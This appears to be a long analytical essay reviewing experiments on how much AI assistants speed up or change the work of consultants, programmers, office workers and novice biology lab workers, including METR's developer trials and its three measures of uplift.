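An earlier experiment at BCG shows that people can be misled even when working in their own field. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place in 2023 and used that April's version of GPT-4. It gave 758 consultants tasks that resembled their normal work. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly, even when people find them about equally hard.

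About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 handled such work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and got grades about a third higher.

The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the materials and a simple prompt. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given only AI and 60% of those also given an overview of how to prompt it. (The average drop is 19 percentage points, though it appears as 19% in the paper's abstract.) Consultants with AI also finished 18% or 30% faster, depending on the group, so AI would have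 seemed to help if the study had measured only time.

This was a single case that the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong, so it can't show how often AI misleads consultants in practice. It does show that AI can mislead them even on work they know.

### Can an outsider tell when the output is wrong?

Both BCG experiments used tasks that GPT-4 got wrong on its own, yet AI raised scores in data science and lowered them in the brand case. A simple formula helps explain why. If a person starts from an AI draft, then

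share of right results = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

where a is the share of drafts that are right, b is the share of right drafts that the person spoils, and r is the share of wrong drafts that the person repairs. AI helps if the total is higher than the share that the person would get right alone.

In the brand case a was close to zero by design, so the result depended almost entirely on r. The consultants reached the right answer 60–71% of the time, a respectable rate of repair but lower than the 84.5% they managed alone. In the data science experiment's coding task a was also near zero, and r was about 3%. But consultants without AI scored 0% on that task, so even very poor checking could not make the result worse. Bad drafts can therefore do more harm to experts than to people who would have failed anyway.

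The formula also separates two explanations for the weak articles by technology specialists at IG. Harvard Business Review reports that many of them pasted in the AI's suggestions because they lacked the judgment to adapt them, which means r was low. But *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes specialists who made the text worse. They cut language that sounded like marketing, shortened articles too much for search engines and removed calls to action. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" That would mean b was high.

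Both may have happened. If outsiders fail to fix bad drafts, an expert should review their work, but if they spoil good drafts, they should edit less. Grading the AI's unedited articles alongside the outsiders' edited versions would help show which problem was larger.

Good writing makes errors harder to spot. In the brand case, graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 10. Right answers written without AI averaged about 6, while wrong answers written with AI scored around 7, after adjustment for differences between the consultants. A manager who judged the recommendations by how convincing they were would have tended to prefer the wrong advice.

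Using AI doesn't necessarily teach people where it fails, either. After the data science tasks, Wiles and colleagues asked participants how likely GPT-4 was to answer certain questions correctly. For four questions that GPT-4 almost never got right, the control group's average estimates were between 65% and 75%, and those of people who had just used ChatGPT were 5 to 10 points higher. Consultants who had been overconfident before the experiment still gained a lot from ChatGPT, though perhaps slightly less than others.

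Some evidence suggests that AI can help outsiders check AI output. The statistics task included erroneous AI output, and consultants with ChatGPT scored 20 points higher on the task as a whole. But the score also covered plots and probabilities, and the questions directed consultants to possible faults, which they would have to find unprompted at work. A direct test would give outsiders an unlabeled mix of right and wrong drafts and count how many of each they accepted.

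The scores in these experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Two of the four papers appeared in journals in 2026, but all four use data from 2023 and 2024, and the three experiments at BCG and Procter & Gamble used versions of GPT-4. Current models could very likely do the coding task unaided, so repeating it would no longer test what a consultant can add. The experiment by Cruces and colleagues in Argentina used a newer model, but it compared education groups rather than professions.

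Better models raise a, the share of drafts that are right, so an outsider's weakness at checking matters less on average. Suppose 95% of drafts are right and nobody spoils a good one. An outsider who repairs nothing gets 95% right, and an expert who repairs 70% of the bad drafts gets 98.5%. For website articles, that difference may not be worth an expert's salary. It matters more where mistakes have serious consequences, because the outsider still leaves more than three times as many errors as the expert, and the errors that remain in a good model's output may be the hardest to notice.

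## Experienced programmers: trials of time saved

Experienced programmers fixing familiar code nearly always finish, with or without AI, so a trial with them mainly measures speedup. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report such a trial by METR, an organization that rates software tasks by how long people take to do them. Sixteen developers submitted 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI. When allowed to, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

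Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This result applies to the tools available from February to June 2025. Much better tools have since replaced them, and METR's own later data point towards a speedup.

Developers had to list their tasks before the draw, so AI could not change what counted as a task. (Studies that count lines of code or finished changes lack this protection, because AI may write longer code and people may split their work into smaller pieces.) In simplified form, the analysis is

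log(time) = a + b × (1 if the developer may use AI, otherwise 0) + g × log(forecast time) + noise

where the forecast is the developer's own guess, made before the draw, of how long the task would take without AI. The change in time is e^b − 1, so a b of 0.17 means 19% longer. The forecast matters because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Raw average times differ by 34%, and adjusting for difficulty brings this down to 19%.

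Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best, while AI seems to have helped where they lacked experience. One developer who was new to Git hooks thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. These comparisons rest on few tasks, and Becker and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

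### Perceived and measured speedup

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the effect of AI. That effect is harder to learn from experience, because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Developers may also have mistaken less effort for less time. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference, and 69% of participants kept using Cursor after the trial.

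### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks and again randomized each task separately. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with the trial.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
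| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. Better tools also don't explain all of the change from +19% to −18%, since only ten of the original sixteen developers returned.

METR (2026) considers the new figures too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some developers away. Refusals to take part therefore don't cleanly measure how useful developers find AI.

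Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and two take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two big tasks, the trial finds no saving at all. (METR's regression averages proportional changes rather than hours, so on all ten tasks it would show 37%.)

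Timing only the finished tasks also hides the saving if the developer submits all ten tasks but abandons the big ones whenever they are randomly assigned to be done without AI. In METR's trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. METR can detect abandoned tasks by comparing completion rates, because it knows what developers submitted, but it has no record of the tasks they withheld.

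Coding agents, which work through a task on their own for minutes or hours, cause a different problem. Developers often did something unrelated while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Over a long enough period,

tasks finished per hour = tasks in progress at once ÷ hours per task

A developer who does one task at a time might finish one every two hours. If the same developer runs three agents on separate tasks and each task takes three hours, they finish one every hour. Each task takes 50% longer, but output doubles. The trial therefore understates the benefit of AI if developers included waiting in the times they recorded, but it may not if they recorded only their own active minutes.

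METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much faster. I think the direction is right, but that depends on developers knowing which tasks gain most from AI, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), partly tests this. Across the whole sample, AI saved about 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so their predictions seem to be somewhat informative. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying alternatives and reports no margins of error.

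TFD also made a rough correction, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the cases with the largest gains in the data. This gives a saving of 20%. The correction is deliberately generous, but it can't account for missing tasks that would have gained more than any in the sample, such as a 20-hour job that AI does in two hours.

### Why better AI makes the trial worse

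If developers submit only tasks that would take at most three times as long by hand as with AI, no task in the trial can show more than a threefold speedup, however good AI becomes. When AI improves enough to push a task past that limit, developers stop submitting it, and the average no longer includes its large saving. The measured average speedup can therefore stay flat, or even fall, while the true average rises.

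Eventually, some work can't be timed without AI because developers are no longer willing to do it by hand, though they still could and used to. On a completion curve, this looks the same as capability extension because almost nobody without AI finishes, even though the cause is reluctance rather than lack of skill.

Becker and colleagues point out that heavy users of AI may lose some of their ability to program without it. A later trial would then show a larger speedup because developers in the no-AI group had become slower. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern. In this randomized trial of 52 developers, those with AI assistance scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. The trial studied learning, though, and doesn't show that experienced developers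 forget what they know.

### Other ways to measure the saving

METR has proposed several replacements for its design. The most direct is a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay. Most people will put up with a few days without AI for enough money, so fewer would refuse to take part or withhold tasks. But the trial would be expensive, and too short to capture gains that take months to build up.

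Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit. But they would no longer be working on code they had known for years, which is much of what made the first trial informative. Fixed tasks also usually have time limits, and researchers have no completion times to compare when developers don't finish. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a small test at a robotics company in which developers with an agent completed only 3 of 12 attempts within the limit on the first day. On one task, nobody finished in time, with or without the agent. As a compromise, researchers could draw tasks at random from a project's existing backlog, so that the work is real but developers don't choose it.

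METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join because they might have to work for months without AI. Such trials also need far more participants, because developers differ so much. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company experiments that gave randomly chosen developers an older AI tool that suggests code as people type. Even with 4,867 developers, the estimated 26% rise in completed tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

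Questionnaires cost little and need no group working without AI, but the speedup people perceive differs from the speedup that trials measure. In a survey by METR (2026) on how AI had changed the value of people's work, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind. If knowing about one trial can shift people's answers, those answers are an unreliable basis for estimating speedup.

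Records of real work with agents don't rely on memory. In a separate note, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same results, and divided by the time the staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, because people give AI the tasks that suit it and may ask it for things they would otherwise have skipped. In a check on only 34 cases, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones. Seven METR employees aren't comparable with 57 open-source developers, but even if they were, a lower bound of a few percent and an upper bound of thirteenfold would leave the size of the speedup very uncertain.

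The remaining proposal, testing agents on their own, shows what AI can complete without help. It doesn't measure how much time a person saves.

### From time per task to output

Many companies care more about how much their developers deliver than about hours per task. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the main program. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The monthly average per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

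The study was not randomized, and developers who adopted AI early had already been far more productive than others. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output with their own past output and with that of colleagues in the same months. This gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times as many pull requests. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the increase came with continued use. That later increase is less certain, because developers who submit more code also accumulate more AI use, so their higher output may partly be the cause of their AI use rather than the result.

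Median pull requests grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's first trial used old, large projects, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to from their headline figures.

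They also measure different things. At this company, output rose even though individual changes took longer. Adjusting for size, pull requests labeled as AI-written after the target took about 22% longer from first change to final decision than others by the same author in the same month. That is calendar time, and much of it was spent waiting for review, when a developer could start the next task.

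Someone still had to check the code, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

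More pull requests needn't mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. For developers who had adopted every type of tool, up to agents that work unsupervised, the effects were:

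| Outcome | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by bottlenecks. AI multiplies the code, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production, with both inputs starting at 1 and equal weights chosen for illustration, that gives

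output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. The model fits the data, but Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the same pattern the model is meant to explain, so the fit doesn't prove that human bottlenecks are the cause. Developers may also have put more into each release, which wouldn't show up in a count of releases.

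Company data show a similar pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared about 700 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but completed work items and whole projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer and more often led to revisions. Chen and Stratton also checked whether work items had become bigger, which could have hidden a gain, and found no sign that they had.

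Neither study assigned AI at random. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that did, though with social scientists instead of programmers. Anthropic gave 400 who hadn't yet adopted coding agents two months of access to its agent, Claude Code. Over six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but didn't submit or post more papers. The control group could also use AI, and 25% of them used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code, so the trial measures the effect of offering access more than the effect of using AI. Six months is also short for academic research, and the researchers may still turn the extra projects into papers or abandon them.

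## Tasks nobody would have done without AI: METR's three measures of uplift

People who get AI usually change which tasks they do. They do more of the tasks AI has made quick, and they take on work they would otherwise have skipped, like the Microsoft developer's script for tedious web updates. Estimates of how much AI helps them therefore depend on which tasks the researcher times. In May 2026, METR defined three measures that handle this differently.

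Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster AI makes the mix of tasks a person did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the mix they do with AI would have taken without it. Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their total work is with AI, after they rearrange their time. ("New tasks" means everything in a working day once AI is available, including work that doesn't use it.)

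Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a mathematical companion to METR's note, give the formulas:

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁

uplift in value = u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀)

Here t is the hours a task takes, x is how many times the person does it, and u is the value of everything they do. A subscript 0 means without AI, 1 means with AI, and Σ sums over all kinds of task. METR writes the results as percentage gains, so a ratio of 1.5 becomes +50%.

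In the more extreme of METR's two examples, a software engineer has eight hours a day for documents and code changes. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while AI cuts a code change from five hours to one. The value of the day is √(documents × code changes), so the engineer always does best by spending half the day on each.

| | Documents | Code changes | Value | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
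|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 0.8 | 1.79 | 8 | 4.8 |
| New tasks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 |

Uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 4.8, or +67%. Uplift on new tasks is 24 ÷ 8, or +200%. Value rises from 1.79 to 4, or +124%. All three figures correctly describe the same engineer with the same tool. The gap between them grows with the speedup. In METR's simpler example, where AI only cuts a code change from one hour to half an hour, the figures are +33%, +50% and +41%.

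### Why uplift in value lies in between

METR expects uplift in value to be at least as large as uplift on old tasks and no larger than uplift on new tasks, as the example of the engineer's day illustrates.

With AI, the old tasks take 4.8 hours instead of eight. The engineer could keep the old mix and do 1.67 times as much of everything, which would be worth 1.67 times as much. The engineer would switch to a different mix only if it were worth at least that much, so uplift in value can't be lower than uplift on old tasks.

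Without AI, the new tasks would take 24 hours. In an eight-hour day the engineer could have done a third of them, for a third of their value, but chose a different mix of tasks because it was worth more. The day's work without AI was therefore worth at least a third of the day's work with it, so AI can't have more than tripled the value.

This argument assumes that the engineer knows how long each task takes and picks the most valuable mix of tasks for a fixed number of hours. It also assumes that doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much, a property called homogeneity of degree one.

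That last assumption fails when extra output is worth less and less. Suppose value is the square root of METR's formula, so that doubling all output raises value by only 41%. The engineer would make the same choices, but value would rise by 50%, which is less than the uplift on old tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill also define uplift in value as the time the person would have needed without AI to produce equally valuable work, divided by the time it takes with AI. On that definition, the engineer's uplift stays at +124%. In other cases, the uplift can depend on whether "equally valuable" refers to the old day's work or the new day's.

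Mistaken beliefs can also change the order of the measures. Suppose documents and code changes each take an hour, and an engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for documents but doesn't speed up code, so uplift on old tasks is 33%. If the engineer wrongly believes that AI helps with code and switches to two documents and seven code changes, uplift on new tasks is only 13% and value falls by 6%. Such mistakes are realistic, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR adds that people may use AI for a task because they want to learn how to use it, that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks, and that it is hard to give people an incentive to maximize their productivity.

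### The same problem in the cost of living

The ordering comes from the theory of price indices. In 1924 the Russian economist A. A. Konüs analyzed how much more money a household needs to live as well as it did before prices changed. Nobody can observe that amount directly, but statisticians can add up the price of a fixed basket of goods.

Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, explains that pricing the old basket at the new prices overstates the rise in the cost of living, because households switch away from whatever has become relatively expensive. Using the new basket instead understates the rise, because nobody would have chosen that basket at the old prices.

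METR's framework uses hours in place of money, tasks in place of goods, and value in place of the standard of living. Uplift measures how far the hours needed to produce a given value have fallen. The old basket of tasks overstates the hours now needed, so it gives an upper bound on hours and a lower bound on uplift.

When the two baskets produce similar estimates, Diewert recommends their geometric mean as an approximation to the true index. For METR's engineer, √(1.67 × 3) is 2.24, which matches the uplift in value exactly. The geometric mean is appealing because researchers can observe or estimate task times and counts much more easily than value. But it works badly when the two estimates are far apart, and they are furthest apart for tasks that nobody did before AI.

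### When the task used to be impossible

METR's value formula can't describe a person who did no coding before AI, because it assigns zero value to a day without code changes. A variant, not from METR, defines value as (√documents + √code changes)². Documents then have value on their own, but a mixture is worth more. Doubling both quantities still doubles the value.

Before AI, the engineer can't write code and spends eight hours on eight documents, for a value of 8. With AI, a code change takes an hour, so the engineer does four documents and four code changes, for a value of (2 + 2)² = 16.

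Uplift on old tasks is zero because the eight documents still take eight hours, while uplift on new tasks is infinite because no amount of time would have been enough to make the four code changes without AI. On the third measure, the total value of the work has doubled.

The infinite figure isn't a quirk of the word "impossible", as the same formula shows when code changes were merely slow before AI:

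| Hours per code change without AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +15% | +67% | +200% |
| 50 | +2% | +96% | +2,450% |
| 500 | +0.2% | +99.6% | +24,950% |
| Impossible | 0% | +100% | Infinite |

The harder coding was before AI, the less of it the engineer did. Uplift on old tasks therefore shrinks towards zero even as AI makes a bigger difference. Uplift on new tasks grows without limit, although value hardly changes after the second row. In the 500-hour row, the geometric mean implies a roughly sixteenfold increase in productivity, but the value of the day has only doubled.

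A study that times the tasks people did before AI will therefore miss capability extension, and one that times the tasks they took on with AI can greatly exaggerate it. Uplift in value is a sensible measure, but only if someone knows what the new work is worth.

### Pricing a task that nobody did

Economists call a similar difficulty the new goods problem. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, points out that consumers can't buy a product at any price before it goes on sale, so in a sense its price "might as well be infinite". Taken literally, an infinite starting price would imply that every new product, even a breakfast cereal, improves the cost of living infinitely.

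In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested using the lowest price at which demand would be zero, now called the reservation price. *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) estimated that for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, launched in 1989, this was about twice the actual price. Shoppers could already buy other kinds of Cheerios, which limited how much they would pay for the new one.

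For a task that nobody did, the equivalent is the number of hours below which the person would start doing it. For example, suppose an office worker wants some small apps that each take 100 hours to build without AI and half an hour with it. The worker would build none if each took three hours or more, and builds five a month at half an hour each. Between those points, the number of apps rises in a straight line as the time per app falls.

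Counting 99.5 hours saved per app gives almost 500 hours a month, which overstates the saving because this person would never have spent those hours. Replacing the 100 hours with the reservation cost of three hours reduces the saving to 2.5 hours per app, or 12.5 hours a month. This is still too high, because only the first app is worth close to three hours, and the fifth is worth barely more than the half hour it takes. Hausman's approximation therefore halves the total to 6.25 hours, about an eightieth of the original figure.

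Some tasks have no finite reservation cost. The engineer in the impossible-task example would write at least a little code however many hours it took, yet value only doubles, because the amount of code falls so quickly as the cost rises. Hausman's (1997) estimate for voice messaging by local phone companies has the same feature. In his model, demand never quite reaches zero at any price, but the benefit to consumers is finite, at $1.27 billion in 1994. (The standard error is $0.61 billion, so the true figure could be far lower or higher.)

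Hausman could estimate demand for voice messaging because its monthly price ranged from $2.80 to $11 across states and years. Researchers studying AI rarely have that much variation, since they usually see how much of a task people do under only two conditions, with AI and without it.

### Cadillac tasks

METR uses "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. The office worker's apps are an example. Cunningham and Whitfill give a real one: one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. They argue that the gain was only modest, because he had built almost no such software before, which is evidence that it was worth little relative to the time it would have taken.

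This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If someone never did a task that would have taken 500 hours, the task was presumably worth less than 500 hours to them, but it could have been worth five hours or 400. The engineer in the impossible-task example had never written code either, yet doing so doubled the value of the day.

Cunningham and Whitfill's own case has better evidence. Cursor and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had already made such apps easier to build, but one of the two still hadn't thought them worth the effort. Their value to him must therefore have been lower than the effort they took with those tools. With each successive AI model, the same task takes less effort, a bit like the varying price of voice messaging, so researchers could learn roughly what a task is worth by recording when people start doing it.

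Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks may also help explain why many workers report feeling two to ten times more productive while economic growth remains modest.

### How much AI-assisted work is extra

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its AI, Claude. On average, they estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. They also said they used Claude in 59% of their work, so the extra work would be roughly 16% of all their work.

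The 27% figure is imprecise because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered only five answers, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, the respondents' true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%, and the survey could not have produced a figure below 10%. The question was fairly strict, though, because it covered only work that "no one would have done" without Claude, which should exclude tasks that a colleague would have picked up.

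Some of the extra work sounds like Cadillac tasks, such as interactive dashboards that were nice to have. Engineers also mentioned documentation, testing and small fixes to long-standing annoyances. Anthropic classified 8.6% of tasks in its internal Claude Code records as such fixes. Other work was closer to capability extension. One engineer who normally worked on parts of software that users don't see built a complex user interface and said, "I would not have been able to do it, definitely not on time". A share of work also doesn't measure value, since a single successful experiment could be worth more than a hundred dashboards.

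Anthropic's staff may have overestimated the share of extra work because they work for the company that makes Claude and their answers weren't anonymous. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to respond. But the most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Current models can do much more, so the share may well have grown.

METR's study of its staff's Claude Code transcripts measures uplift on new tasks, and only for work done with that tool. METR reports that one staff member reviewed eight of their own code changes and found 3.5 that they would not have done without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the time it would have taken to do all eight by hand. If they were worthless, this person's speedup on the eight would fall by almost half. They were presumably worth at least the time spent on them with AI, and eight changes are far too few to show what is typical.

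The figures also leave out the rest of the working day. If someone codes for four hours at a fourfold speedup and spends four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten, the eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours without AI, an overall speedup of 2.5. The language model that estimated the unaided times probably overestimated them. When METR asked several of these staff members to judge their own speedup over a few days, all gave lower figures.

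Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It looked at what 41 core contributors finished on each working day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% (about two days out of 101) a year earlier. Nobody can do 24 hours' work by hand in a normal working day, so these engineers would have produced something else without AI. Epoch therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved.

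Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the task themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours speeding up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model, which means training it further. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The design is practical because no one had to work without AI, but it compares two models rather than AI with no AI. It also can't measure any benefit from switching to different work.

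### Asking people about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times faster. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, the median respondent reported a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

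Value rose less than speed, as the framework predicts if people answered the speed question with their new tasks in mind. METR had expected an even larger gap. Suppose an academic spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up anything else. The speedup for the week is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if hardly anyone needs the website.

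The value figures are people's guesses about what they would have done without AI. METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver equally valuable work, which is close to Cunningham and Whitfill's time-based definition. It also asked what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. METR designed the two questions to give matching answers, but the answers didn't match. Diminishing returns or confusion could explain the difference.

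METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results of the AI-assisted work in only two cases, and concluded that both people had overstated the gain. Two other people's answers seemed doubtful given what AI agents could do at the time. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity or speed than in value. METR had too little information about the last two.

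The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to complete a long survey, although METR paid about 70% of participants, and this may have attracted some who were less interested.

One alternative is to ask what people would accept in exchange for giving up AI. *Experimental Economics and the New Goods Problem* (Diewert, Fox and Schreyer, 2019) proposes experiments of this kind to find the reservation prices of new products. METR's survey included a hypothetical version, and the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries with a language model, some answers exceeded the person's entire estimated pay, and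 employees don't capture most of the value of their own work. METR suggests asking employers instead, and making the question real by taking away some people's AI tools for a month.

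## Novices in a biology laboratory: an eight-week trial

When the concern is misuse, whether a person can do a task at all matters more than what the task is worth. By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biology experts on written tests, which raised the worry that the models could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. But laboratory work also takes physical skill, which written tests don't measure. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in a working laboratory, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

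The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. About half were studying a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. A random draw then gave 76 people the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

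People in the internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but neither group could post questions or message anyone. The trial therefore compared the AI group with novices working alone, not with novices who had a teacher. Active Site supplied the devices and blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group. Four of the 76 said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but leaving them out doesn't change the conclusions.

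Participants got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to find a method and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try again as often as they liked. Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The other two tasks were handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

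### Results for each task

The table includes everyone in the draw, so people who left early count as failures.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
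| Producing a virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Hong and colleagues chose in advance to use completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. It is also the best test of capability extension, since the 6.6% completion rate without AI is close to "almost never". AI users were no more likely to complete all three tasks.

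The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the P value was 0.059. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favor would appear in about 6% of such trials. This was a test for benefit only; a test for either benefit or harm would give a P value of about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the greater chance of finding a gap by luck, so this is suggestive at best. More than half of the internet group also succeeded at growing cells, so even a real gain wouldn't be capability extension.

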